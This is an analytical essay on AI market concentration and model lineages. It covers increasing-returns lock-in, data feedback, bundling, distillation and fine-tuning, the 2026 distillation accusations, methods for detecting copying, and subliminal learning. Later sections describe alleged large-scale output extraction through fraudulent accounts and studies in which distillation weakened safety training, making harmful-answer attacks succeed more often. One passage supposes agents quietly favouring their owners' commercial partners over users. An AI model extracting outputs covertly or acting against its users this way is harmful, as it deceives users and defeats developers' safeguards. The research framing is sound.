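*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, gives each technology's chance of winning. A and B have equal chances from an even start, but A's chance rises to about 75% if it begins 50 adopters ahead. (The appendix gives B's chance as A's when the two types of adopter are equally common, but its general formula is correct.) The chances are very sensitive to the mix of adopters. If 51% of arrivals prefer A instead of 50%, A wins about 98% of the time. If each adopter added 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would be enough for lock-in, and the same 51%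 majority would give A only a 61% chance. The chance order of arrivals therefore matters most when preferences are almost evenly balanced or the returns to adoption are very strong.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In a simpler case, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 8 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next person, and B, which nobody has tried, is still worth 8. If the same 100 people had chosen B, B would be worth 38.

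Everyone in this example chose the best option available at the time. A small subsidy for B would not change the next person's choice, because that would take more than 12. Arthur points out that a government trying to keep two such technologies in use can easily overshoot, because a subsidy large enough to revive the weaker one may drive out the stronger.

All this depends on returns that keep growing. If the benefit from other adopters stops at 8 while the preference gap is 10, no lead will make anyone switch, and the technologies share the market. If the benefit stops at 15, which each technology reaches after 150 adopters, lock-in can happen only before both have 50 adopters. After that, each has gained at least 5, so neither can get more than 10 ahead in benefit. If arrivals are evenly mixed, both will almost certainly reach 50.

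Arthur also describes two cotton-spinning machines that shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the mule could handle more grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. For AI, then, a leader's gain from having more users threatens its rivals only if it keeps growing until it outweighs the differences that customers care about.

### Whether markets lock in to the worse option

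Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on an inferior technology, but not how often this happens. The most famous disputed example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who spent six years rearranging his typewriter's keys so that the typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By 1880 there were perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that did not need the arrangement were appearing. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

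David's explanation begins with touch typing, which was developed in the late 1880s for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was of little use to an office without a typist who knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early, and "on the wrong system".

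David's evidence that the system was wrong came mainly from a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) mentions a reported production gain of about 74%.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition among keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's design. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* summarises their objections to the Navy study, including that Dvorak himself apparently helped to oversee it. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that typists improve when retrained on any layout. The American government's purchasing agency ran a trial in 1956 and, the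 Library of Congress recounts, decided within months to stay with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters in turn accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of distorting the facts, in particular by leaving out information about Earl Strong, who ran the 1956 trial.

Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place. This does not fully answer David's argument, because a layout that suited a machine with typebars may not be the best one for a computer. Arthur thought bad lock-in most often occurred when people chose a technology for good reasons and could not drop it when conditions changed.

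The Navy's ten-day figure is a problem for David's argument. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the general rule that it makes sense to stay with an old technology unless the discounted gain from switching exceeds the cost. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, staying with QWERTY made no sense. David replies that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm. That is a good reason to avoid an investment that takes years to pay off, but an employer who recovers the money in ten days loses nothing if the typist leaves after a year. Either the Navy's figure was much too favourable, or employers cared less about typing speed than David assumes.

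QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can outlast the machine it was made for, but it does little to show that markets get stuck with standards much worse than the alternatives. In his reply to critics, David stressed that estimating any harm involves difficult comparisons with a history that did not happen.

Economists have argued for decades about whether the market locked in an inferior keyboard layout, QWERTY, even though typing speed is easy to measure. It would be much harder to show that a market had settled on an AI model with worse values, because people disagree about which values are worse. Anyone who wants several value systems as a hedge also has reason to worry about lock-in to a model that seems good, because the market's choice could still turn out to be wrong.

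### The data feedback loop

Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies, so no company can win adopters by cutting its price. AI developers own their models and can sell below cost, so one with rich investors can gain an early lead this way, and a follower can catch up. Each person in Arthur's model also chooses only once, whereas AI users can change provider from month to month or use several at once, which economists call multihoming. An early lead will therefore not last unless it makes the leader's product better or makes its customers reluctant to leave.

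When people use a model, they leave behind conversations, corrections and ratings. The developer can train the next model on this data, which could make it better and attract more users, who leave behind more data. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call this loop a key mechanism by which a market could tip towards one company. They model the loop in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026).

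In that model, customers choose mostly by capability but also have personal tastes. If four companies charge the same price and one has a model 10% more capable than the other three, it gets about 30% of the market instead of 25%. Each company's stock of useful data, D, then changes over time according to

change in D = ηQ − μD,

where Q is how much people use its model, η (eta) is the amount of useful training data that each unit of use produces, and μ (mu) is the rate at which old data go out of date. With steady use, the stock settles at ηQ/μ. A company that has twice as many users ends up with twice as much data, but its advantage from users it had years ago gradually disappears. More data and computing power improve the model, while falling behind the leader makes a company's existing model lose value faster.

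Zhang and Zhang simulated four companies, one of which started with 10% more data, and varied the ratio η/μ from 0.5 to 2.5. When the ratio was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the companies ended up with equal shares, an HHI of about 0.25. Above 1.5, the advantage grew until one company had the whole market. A small change in how well companies learn from their users could therefore turn a stable market of four into a monopoly, even if no company acted improperly.

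It is much less clear which side of the threshold the real market is on. Zhang and Zhang did not measure their normal value for the ratio, 1.2, but chose it because it is below the threshold. They also ran 500 simulations with randomly altered settings to check that the results were robust, but these changed the ratio by at most 20%, to a maximum of 1.44, so none crossed the threshold.

Their own formula does not support the figure of 1.5 either. According to the formula, the market becomes unstable when

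(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ.

Here N is the number of companies, θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, γ is the returns to scale in training, α is the share of computing power in training, and δ is the penalty for falling behind. When the data stock has settled at ηQ/μ, the first factor is 1, so η/μ drops out of the condition. With the paper's normal settings, the left side is 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.58, and the right side is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts instability in a case that was stable in the simulation, although Zhang and Zhang report that the two agree closely. Two regimes are plausible, but 1.5 is best treated as a property of one simulation.

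Another of their simulations suggests that spending can matter more than a head start in data. With η/μ at its normal value, they permanently raised one company's investment by half, and that company had nearly the whole market within five years. When companies started from unequal positions but invested alike, the differences disappeared over about ten years. In this model, the market stays stable only if companies keep spending at similar rates. High and rising training costs could therefore upset that stability even if user data do not.

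### Diminishing returns to data

The main reason to expect the feedback loop to weaken is that additional data help less and less. Zhang and Zhang rely on scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error has the form

E + A/C^φ + B/D^φ,

where C is computing power, D is data, φ (phi) sets how quickly each helps, A and B are constants, and E is an error that no amount of either can remove. If φ were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Starting from an error of 1 due to limited data, the first increase removes 0.5 and the second only 0.25.

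Suppose that a leader always has ten times as much data as its follower, and that each tenfold increase in data halves a company's error. When their stocks of data are 10 and 1, their errors are 0.5 and 1. When both stocks have grown tenfold, the errors are 0.25 and 0.5, so the gap in error has halved although the ratio of their data is the same. This resembles the case in Arthur's model in which the benefit of more adopters levels off and the technologies coexist.

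However, scaling laws mostly describe a model's initial training on an enormous body of text. User data may behave differently, because they record what customers want and where the model fails. A developer may also keep learning from rare requests after common ones have stopped being informative. Zhang and Zhang themselves assume that a small reduction in error can be worth a lot when it lets a model do something new, such as write working code. More direct evidence would come from training otherwise identical models on different amounts of user feedback and comparing how well they perform users' tasks.

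The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues suggest that teaching a model values, as opposed to skills, does not take very much data. If one in a hundred users rated an answer each day, a developer with a million daily users would collect 100,000 ratings in ten days, about as many as it took to overcome the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. A much larger rival would collect them faster, but that would not obviously give its model better values.

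The feedback loop mainly protects the company that holds the data, which can use the data to train any model. It also gives the lineage some protection, because conversation records contain the old model's answers as well as the users' questions. A new model trained on those answers can inherit some of the old model's values.

Ratings, by contrast, can push a model towards whatever its users approve of. If a developer trained on ratings alone, its models could gradually lose the values they started with, and the models of rivals with similar users might shift in the same direction. The feedback loop can therefore keep a company in the lead while its models' values change.

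### Network effects

Data feedback differs from a network effect, in which each user benefits directly from the presence of other users. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable when more connecting lines use it. People often put data feedback and network effects together, and *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists both among the forces that may concentrate AI markets. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates increasing returns with both Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, but the cases are rather different. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, whereas a friend's searches make a search engine more useful only to the extent that the company learns from them.

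A chatbot is more like a search engine. Zhang and Zhang observe that research on network effects has mostly dealt with benefits users give one another, whereas language models have wider effects on knowledge and innovation. If someone uses a model to make a discovery and publishes it, customers of rival models benefit too, and nobody gains a reason to switch providers.

Network effects could be stronger for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Shops and software companies may build connections first for the agent with the most users, which would make that agent more useful and attract more users. Colleagues may want to share one system, and two agents made by the same company may be able to arrange a meeting or a sale more easily.

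Expectations matter more in such markets, because people care about what others will choose as well as what they have already chosen. In Arthur's view, a belief that one technology will win can come true even if there was little reason for it. A company that persuades software makers that its agent will become the standard may therefore gain an advantage before it has the most users.

These network effects would protect whoever controls the connections. If any agent can use the connections, as interoperability rules could require, the network effects protect no particular company. They also do little to protect a lineage or a value system. A shop's connection to an agent lets the agent see prices and place orders, and it should keep working when the company puts a different model behind the agent.

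### Switching costs and personal agents

Even without network effects, users may stay with a provider because leaving is too much trouble. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that this will matter much more for personal agents than for models. He says people and organisations can replace one language model with another fairly easily for most tasks, but an agent is harder to leave when it has learned its user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar, email and social media accounts. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft all offer personal agents, and von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, and von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

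A user's ties to an AI agent differ in how hard they are to break. The agent's memory of the user is probably mostly text, which a new agent could read if the old provider allowed copying. Integrations with other services take more work to replace, since someone has to build and set up each connection again, and a service may partner with only one provider. Permissions also depend on trust. Someone who has let one agent make payments for a year without trouble may hesitate to give a new one the same access, even if doing so takes only a minute.

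The rule about discounted gains can show how large switching costs must be to keep a user with a provider. Suppose a rival agent is worth $2 a month more to a user who discounts the future at 1% a month. If that advantage lasted forever, it would be worth $200, and the user should switch if the expense and trouble of switching came to less than that. If the old provider is likely to catch up after six months, the advantage is worth only about $12.

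Zhang and Zhang think rapid progress prevents stable dominance by letting better products overtake the leader. But if the lead changes often, switching to the new leader benefits customers only briefly, so a fairly small switching cost is enough to keep them where they are. A newcomer would then need a large or lasting advantage to draw many users away. People who already use several agents avoid much of the switching cost because they have set up the alternatives.

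All these ties connect a user to a company's service rather than to a particular model. The provider stores the memories, maintains the integrations and holds the permissions, and it can keep all three when it replaces the model. The replacement could be the provider's own next model, which would belong to the same lineage, or one bought from another developer. Users would stay in either case, although some would notice a difference in manner or judgement.

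Switching costs can even make a value system less secure. If users find it hard to leave, a company has less reason to preserve the judgement that made them choose its agent. It can then, for example, make the agent more favourable to its commercial partners without losing many customers. Von Thun adds that users may be unable to tell whether an agent is acting in their interest or its owner's, in which case they would not know they had a reason to leave.

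Some users are attached to a model's character, and they help protect it as long as they can switch to another model. A small developer with distinctive values therefore benefits from low switching costs, because it can win customers from larger companies more easily and its own customers can hold it to the values they chose it for.

### Bundling with existing products

A company can also give its agent an advantage by bundling it with products people already use. Von Thun gives the examples of Google bundling Gemini with Search and Android, Meta bundling Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundling Copilot with Office. He says that large technology companies are also restricting rivals' access to their platforms and buying potential challengers.

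Bundling works even if the agent does not improve with use and users can leave it without difficulty. A bundled agent is already on the phone or in the word processor, often at no visible extra charge, so a separate agent has to be better by enough to justify finding it, setting it up and perhaps paying for it. Many people will never compare the two. If the platform's owner also denies a rival access to messages or documents, the rival's agent may be worse at the task however good its model is.

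When returns to adoption are increasing, a slight push from bundling can have a large effect. In the example from Arthur's model, raising the share of people who initially prefer A from 50% to 51% raised its chance of winning from one-half to about 98%. That figure does not apply to AI, where people can choose again and companies can respond. But if use does improve a product, a company that starts with millions of customers from an older business does not need luck to gain an early lead.

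Bundling protects the company that owns the older product. If Microsoft put another developer's model behind Copilot, most people who use Copilot because it comes with Office would keep using it. So bundling can sustain a lineage that few people would have chosen, but only while the product's owner wants it. A developer that reaches most of its users through another company's product could lose all of those users through one purchasing decision by that company. The same decision could bring an unfamiliar lineage, with a different value system, to hundreds of millions of people at once.

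## Copying leading models through their outputs and their weights

A company can copy a leading developer's model and so obtain much of what that developer has learned, even if the company has few users, little data of its own and no older product to bundle with its agent. If the model is available only as a service, the company can train its own model on the answers. If the developer has published the weights, the company can download and modify them. Both methods cost far less than training a leading model from scratch, and both make the new model a descendant of the one it copies.

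### Distillation from outputs

Distillation begins with a collection of prompts. A developer that wants a student model to write good code gathers many coding tasks, sends them to the teacher and keeps the answers that pass its checks, for instance by running the code. It then trains the student to reproduce these answers one token at a time. At each position the student gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more probable. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

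−Σₙ log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the student gives to a token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. Averaged over many answers, this quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A large enough student with enough examples would therefore answer as the teacher does on the kinds of prompts that the developer collected. The formula guarantees nothing about other prompts.

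Here the student learns only from the text the teacher produced, whereas in logit distillation it learns from all the probabilities the teacher gave at each position. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70%, "perhaps" 20% and "no" 10%, a sampled answer provides only one of those words, while logit distillation provides all three probabilities. A company can get these probabilities from its own models and from any open-weight model, but usually not from a rival's service. Developers routinely distil their own models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 as recent families that use distillation to improve their smaller models.

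A developer can also have the teacher model grade several of the student's answers, then train the student towards high grades. The teacher takes the place of the reward model in post-training, so the training data includes its grades but need not include any of its text.

### Fine-tuning and merging open weights

With published weights, a developer can skip the questions and answers. It loads the finished model and continues training on examples of its own. To save money, it can leave each large matrix of weights W as it is and train only a small correction, the adapter:

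W′ = W + BA.

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns, the two matrices that make up the correction contain about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Someone with modest equipment can therefore produce a new model that keeps nearly everything the base model learned.

Merging combines two fine-tuned models without further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of their weights, λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂. This generally works only if both models come from the same base, because otherwise weights at the same position serve different functions. Merging therefore combines models from the same lineage more often than models from different lineages. It is also uncommon. In a sample of popular models from Hugging Face, merged models received 3.8% of downloads in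 2023 and 1.3% in 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

Developers often combine the two kinds of copying. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning produced by its own model R1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, started from the weights of a model made by Alibaba, a rival company, and learned its style of reasoning from R1. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, puts its downloads at 24.7 million by May 2026.

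### More companies, fewer origins

Copying lets more companies compete, but it also makes it harder to earn back the cost of an original model. The Cournot example with room for nine firms shows both effects. Suppose copying lets a newcomer match the leaders for a quarter of the training cost F. The ratio of market size to training cost is then 400 for newcomers instead of 100, so the market has room for 19 firms. With 19 firms competing, each earns F/4 before training costs. That just covers a copier's training cost, but a developer that paid the full F loses three-quarters of it.

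The example overstates the loss, because its firms sell identical products. A real leader can charge more until the copies appear. Copiers also need new models to copy, so if they drove out every original developer, their own progress would eventually stall.

The measure D shows how copying can affect diversity. Suppose two unrelated developers each hold half the market, giving two effective lineages. Six newcomers then train on the first developer's outputs, and all eight companies end up with equal shares. The HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.125, so the effective number of companies rises from two to eight. But seven of the eight models are now related. If each pair of them has a similarity of 0.6 by descent, the expected similarity is (8 + 42 × 0.6)/64, or about 0.52. The effective number of lineages then falls slightly, to 1.9, although there are four times as many companies. At a pairwise similarity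 of 0.3, the effective number would be 3.1. The newcomers add to diversity if the pairwise similarity is below about 0.57.

Anyone who wants AI models to have a variety of values therefore has reasons both to welcome copying and to worry about it. A small developer with unusual values may be unable to afford a competitive model unless it copies a leading model's skills. Copying helps diversity if the developer can then train in its own values, but if the leading model's values come along with the skills, the newcomer mostly adds another seller with similar values.

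### The dispute of 2026

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of violating these restrictions on a very large scale. OpenAI made the accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the most detailed public accusation, alleges that three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 (about 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

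Anthropic says that the three companies wanted Claude's strongest skills, which are coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. It also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These claims remain allegations, and Anthropic's announcement described the kinds of records behind them without including the records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. But few outsiders could know as much as Anthropic does about the traffic on its service.

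In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, they said DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had extracted billions of tokens from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory names all three developers that Anthropic had named. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own reports, in which case their accusation and Anthropic's are not independent evidence.

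China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". There is at least one reported example. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. If this is right, and if Anthropic is right about Moonshot, a line of descent could run from Claude through Kimi to Inkling, passing from an American company to a Chinese one and then to another American one.

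The best-documented cases come from Chinese developers' own publications. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, draws on a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A third group, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several agents.

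These documents establish that Chinese developers have trained models on American outputs, some of them openly, but not that they collected outputs covertly on the scale that Anthropic and the agencies allege. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax are about 2,600 times the number of answers in the Shanghai project. The government documents encourage distillation in industry but do not tell companies to copy American models. According to an American official, Chinese regulators at a July 2026 meeting defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

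The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The larger its role, the more the leading Chinese models should be counted as derived from American ones rather than as independent lineages that have borrowed some skills.

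The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. In a market of such developers, models would improve only as fast as the ones they were distilled from.

### Signs of copying in finished models

Outsiders would need to rely less on accusations of copying if developers disclosed their training data, but developers increasingly keep it private. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data received 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025. Researchers have therefore looked for signs in finished models that they were trained on another model's outputs.

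One sign of copying is that a model identifies itself as another company's model. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) questioned models indirectly about their identity and counted how often they falsely claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 25% of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, almost never did. Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Max often referred to Claude, whereas its open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT.

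These slips are weak evidence of deliberate distillation. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B failed the test 21% of the time, and the finished assistant never did. One would also expect this pattern if the base model's training data had included chatbot conversations among other web text, and post-training had then taught the assistant its proper name. Llama 3.1-70B shows the same pattern, with the base model failing 29% of the time and the assistant 8%.

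Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, ran a similar test on 16 newer models and found rates of false identity from 0% to 82%. Between two successive versions, the rate fell from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen. The developers probably trained the later versions more heavily on their own identity, as Krishna and Jain suggest, since the models' ancestry is unlikely to have changed so much in one update. If so, a low rate does not rule out that a model learned from a teacher model.

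Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude and 3.63 for Llama 3.1-70B. To check the measure, they trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. This confirms that distillation raises the score, but a high score does not prove that a model was distilled from GPT-4o, because models can resemble each other for other reasons.

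It is hard to identify which model's outputs another model was trained on. In a controlled experiment, *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the small model GPT-2, each on the outputs of one of five teachers, and tried to identify each copy's teacher. Similarity between the texts was nearly useless, but grammatical patterns worked better. A classifier trained on the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, identified the right teacher in roughly 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

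Student models evidently learn their teachers' sentence patterns along with the task. However, the method works only if the list of candidate teachers includes the true one, and a student with several teachers or a lot of later training would be harder to trace. Outsiders can therefore find suspicious resemblances between commercial models, but they cannot yet confirm or refute an allegation like Anthropic's from the models alone.

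### Whether values travel with skills

Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that a student model can learn values from its teacher's answers in the same way as it learns anything else, because the answers contain them. This does not take much data. The smallest campaign that Anthropic alleged involved 150,000 exchanges, which is more than the number of preferences Christian and colleagues needed to overcome the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models. However, an exchange about code may carry much less information about values than a preference does.

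Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they trained a student on the sequences, and the student came to prefer the same animal. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their starting weights were independent.

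A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains why the base matters. Let θ be the base model's weights and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, this change alters the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student that also starts from θ and takes one training step towards the teacher's output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

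Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. For a small step, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

Later work has qualified the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment on Pythia, a family of small research models that differ in controlled ways. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the probability of naming that animal rose in those cases.

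| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are far above chance, so a shared base is not necessary, but without one the typical effect almost disappears. Between Pythia and OLMo, a research family with a different design, 14% of students exceeded every control, and the median rise was 2.5 points.

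These models had as few as 160 million parameters, and Tang and colleagues were looking for any settings under which transfer occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between much larger OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, which is closer to how companies distil. Animal preferences are also a poor stand-in for values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) observes that when a teacher loves owls, researchers cannot tell from the usual experiment whether the student has learned to love owls or only to mention them.

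When a company distils a rival's model into a base of its own, the hidden route is therefore probably weak, and the teacher's values will mostly arrive through what its answers say, which the company can read and filter. Filtering the text would not block the hidden route, which is a greater concern within one open-weight family because many developers start from the same base and may train on one another's outputs.

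Students do not pick up some other properties of the teacher. In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, students trained on text sampled from a teacher learned its broad knowledge, but mostly did not learn behaviour it showed only in rare circumstances. Much of what people want from a model's values concerns rare circumstances, such as a request for help with a serious crime, and prompts about coding would seldom elicit the relevant behaviour.

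Studies of safety and fairness after distillation report losses more often than gains. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled harmless instruction data into three students. On most safety tests, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded more often than before distillation. On one test, the success rate for a Gemma student rose by 35 percentage points. Distillation therefore weakened safety training that the students already had, which is different from failing to pass on the teacher's.

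*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary assistants. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers more often (10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9%) and toxic answers slightly more often. But they protected private information better, leaking it 50% of the time in one test designed to extract it, compared with 97% for the ordinary assistants.

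Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, give two reasons why a student model can match its teacher's performance but be less truthful or less ethical. Few of the training prompts call for those qualities, and a small student uses its limited capacity for the patterns that occur most often. They also found that further training on pairs of good and bad answers partly repaired these losses. It improved students' scores by 5% to 9% on a test of ethical judgement and by 2% to 5% on truthfulness, with little loss of ability. The students were small, with at most 1.2 billion parameters.

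Anthropic argues that copies of Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. These studies give that claim some support but do not test it, because a company that distils a leading model can add its own safety training, as well as values that the leading model's developer would reject. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude how to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If that is true, Claude's outputs were used to make another model reticent in a way chosen by the people writing the prompts.

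A student's values are therefore likely to combine the teacher's common stances with influences from its base model and developer, and the student is likely to lack some of the teacher's behaviour in rare cases. These differences do not always provide a hedge against the teacher's values being wrong. For example, a student that lacks its teacher's refusals because nobody included the right prompts does not represent another view about which values are right.

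### The open families that others build on

Most developers start from the same few published models, although they may start from any. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models using daily counts from Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times, about 46% of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand attribute to American, Chinese and European developers. Llama was second with 476 million.

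Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated tests fetch small models repeatedly, while a company that runs one downloaded copy for a million customers adds only one download. Counting which models other people build on gives better evidence of descent. Lambert and Brand counted new fine-tunes and adapters by the base model named in their records, leaving out copies repackaged for home computers and those with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

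A share of 69% alone contributes 0.69², or 0.476, to the HHI, so that month's new derivatives came from at most 2.1 effective base families. Thousands of developers can work in such a market while most of their models still start from the same base family. If Qwen's base models have a flaw that fine-tuning does not remove, like the persistent leanings that Christian and colleagues found in reward models, most new derivatives may share it.

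However, the dominant family has changed twice in a short time. Mistral, a French company, had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's Llama had 44% in August 2024 before falling to 11%. Developers who fine-tune open models can move to a better base when one appears, because switching mainly means repeating a cheap round of training. So far this part of the market has been concentrated at any given time but not locked in to one family. The leading family also varies with model size. Qwen has 44% of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% among those with more than 250 billion.

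Longpre and colleagues studied a longer period and more kinds of model, including image generators. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell steeply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted. It began to rise again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen, which together had 14% of recent downloads by this count. That figure can't be compared with Lambert and Brand's, because it covers many other kinds of model and counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

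In Longpre and colleagues' data, developers' shares of downloads also depend heavily on who gets credit for each download. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. Groups like lmstudio-community do not train base models. They repackage other developers' models, mostly by quantizing them. Three such groups received more than 22% of recent downloads. Counting downloads by uploader treats these groups as independent suppliers. Counting by lineage, as Longpre and colleagues do in some of their analyses, assigns the downloads to the models that were repackaged.

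The branches of a model family seem to develop in similar directions, judging by the records that Laufer and colleagues studied, so a family with many members may not be very diverse. Base models tend to list many languages, but their fine-tuned descendants list few and drift strongly towards English. A parent model's documentation is also about twice as long as its child's on average. This suggests that developers who work separately respond to similar pressures, though it does not show that values converge.

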